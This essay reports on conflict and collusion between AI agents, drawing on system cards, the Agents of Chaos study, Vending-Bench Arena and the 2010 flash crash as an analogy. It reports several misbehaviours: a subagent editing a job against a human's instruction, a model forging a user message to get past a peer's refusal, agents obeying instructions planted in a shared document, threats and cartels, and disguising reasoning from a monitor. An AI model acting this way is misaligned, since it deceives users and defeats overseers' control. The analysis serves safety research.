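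Smaller versions of the same problem appear in everyday work. A human told a Mythos 5 subagent not to edit a running job. The subagent and its supervising agent both noted this, but the subagent treated an instruction from its supervisor as permission to edit the job anyway. According to a review in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, internal reports suggested that the model can pass on its subagents' claims to users without checking them.

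In a third case, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a more careful subagent refused to post a code review because the request came from another agent and not from the user. Fable 5.1 then tried to start a new subagent with a message that falsely claimed to be from the user and to have the whole review in the user's own words. The user had only typed "post". An automatic permission check blocked the attempt. This deception between agents happened in ordinary use, and its purpose was to finish a task rather than to gain an advantage over a rival.

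#### Two weeks in a live environment

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied how agents deal with strangers in unscripted encounters. They ran six agents, four on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a virtual machine, an email account and access to a chat server. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents normally or tried to break them.

Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. In one case, somebody planted malicious instructions in a shared document, and an agent followed them and passed the document on without being asked. Agents also spread a defamatory claim among themselves. Two other agents kept relaying messages to each other for a long time because neither had a rule for when to stop.

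Agents that believe whatever other agents send them won't start a conflict out of suspicion, but an attacker can use one of them to reach the rest. The deployed agents were also poor at checking who was giving them instructions, and one reassigned administrator access on the orders of someone impersonating its owner. An agent that can't tell its owner from an impostor has no sound basis for trusting another agent, even a peaceful one.

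Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist and did not try to measure how often they happen. They also ignored the software's security advice, which warns against giving untrusted people access to an agent's communication channels. Their agents seldom acted on their own initiative and usually asked a human for detailed instructions even when told to work independently, so they had few occasions to strike first. Newer agents that work for hours without help would have many more.

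### Why training pulls in different directions

A developer alarmed by the Hugging Face incident might train its agents to ignore their peers, while one alarmed by the fight over mathematics problems might train them to cooperate. Anderson argues that each remedy creates a risk of the other failure. Agents trained as a team learn to defer to the team, which makes collusion easier. If developers instead reward each agent for its share of the work, agents gain by exaggerating their contributions or by hiding their methods so that others can't take the credit. Agents trained to compete may learn to exploit and threaten. Those trained to resist manipulation may hold their current goals so firmly that people struggle to correct them.

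His main example is Vending-Bench Arena, the simulated competition between vending-machine businesses in which Claude turned to threats and cartels. Anthropic blamed two kinds of training, one meant to help Claude resist hostile agents and the other specific to business. It left both out of Opus 4.8, so that model's better behaviour doesn't show how much each contributed. Claude may have learned to attack from being trained to defend itself, but it may also have picked up sharp practice from the business training, without fear playing any part.

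The example also complicates Anderson's argument, because the same model engaged in both collusion (the cartel) and conflict (the threat). Making agents less cooperative doesn't reliably prevent collusion, since an agent that pursues only profit will cooperate with a rival or threaten it, whichever is more profitable.

Peace between agents also requires less trust than collusion does. In an assurance game, an agent has to leave the other alone and expect the same in return, but it doesn't have to believe what the other says or do what it asks. For example, the subagent that refused its peer's request to post the review took no action against that peer. Developers could try to reward this behaviour, but they would have to recognise it reliably. Anderson doubts that adding a model to grade the agents' behaviour would be enough. As long as bad behaviour earns a high reward, the agents are under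 pressure to do it more subtly or to collude in hiding it from the grader.

Like Anthropic, Anderson warns that copies of one model are likely to fail together. The fight over the mathematics problems fits this warning, since one flaw in a launch program led many independent agents to attack. He recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally from a different family.

### Automated traders that withdrew

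The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows how precautions can do damage even when nobody attacks. American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report on the crash that September.

The report traces the start of the fall to a large investor that wanted to protect itself against falling prices. It used an algorithm to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate that depended on recent trading volume but not on price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

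The crash became much worse because trading firms withdrew as a precaution. Many had set their trading systems to pause after a sharp price move so that people could check what was happening. The firms worried that the price data were wrong, that their losses would exceed internal limits, or that exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them with half a deal. Some returned with smaller orders, and others left the market. With so few orders remaining, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices more than 60% away from their values moments earlier, including some at a penny and others at $100,000 a share.

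So withdrawal explains the wild prices of individual shares much better than it explains why the market began to fall. The firms' position resembled the stag hunt, because each was safer out of the market, but every departure made it more dangerous for the others to stay. The firms left mostly because they feared bad data and cancelled trades, not an attack by a competitor, so this was not preemption. Deception may also have contributed. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, later pleaded guilty to spoofing other traders with orders he meant to cancel. American authorities said he had been doing it that day, but how much it affected the crash is disputed.

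The fall in the futures market ended after the exchange's system stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and buyers came back. The pause briefly stopped each trader's reaction from setting off the next one, though it didn't change anyone's motives. Krell finds that agents lack this kind of cooling-off period.

### What incident records leave out

A company can report how often its agents fight overall without showing much about how likely they are to fight when they meet. Suppose a model produces a million completions, shares a workspace with another agent in 40 of them, and fights in 10 of those 40. It fights in 0.001% of its completions but in a quarter of its encounters. Anthropic has published the first kind of figure, but not how often its agents shared a directory without trouble, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate per encounter.

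An incident rate can mislead even when the total number of runs is known. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to real systems and found six, or about one in 23,500. But most of its cybersecurity tests have no internet connection, so models in them had little chance to reach an outside system. The rate among runs with a connection must be higher.

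The companies also decide what to publish. In its report on Fable 5.1, Anthropic mentions two further observations by outside partners that it could not describe without a third party's approval. It considers neither as worrying as the mild incident it did describe, but readers cannot check this. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises the company for revealing alarming facts it could have withheld, but adds that his favourable view holds only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Outside investigators can help, and Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks, to investigate the incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

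Motives are harder to establish than events because investigators infer them largely from a model's written reasoning. In the fight over the mathematics problems, some agents changed how they wrote because they thought a filter was scanning their reasoning, so the best evidence of their motives is text they had tried to disguise. Anthropic found other cases in which Mythos 5's internal activity pointed to considerations that were absent from its written reasoning. One of the Hugging Face agents greeted the message board with "OH MY GOD!", which Rao notes doesn't prove that it felt excitement. Similarly, an agent that writes about being under threat may not have attacked for that reason.

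A stealthy conflict might go unrecorded. Monitoring detected the mathematics agents after they had killed many processes and repeatedly discussed decoys and disguises in their reasoning. An agent that quietly slowed a rival's work would be much harder to notice.

A log of every time agents shared a workspace, including when nothing went wrong, would be more useful than a longer list of incidents. It could record whether the agents knew of each other, which acted first, whether any asked a human, and how the encounter ended. Anthropic said in its July report on Opus 5 that it planned to analyse settings with several agents. In September it still described its automated audit's coverage of these settings as "relatively thin".
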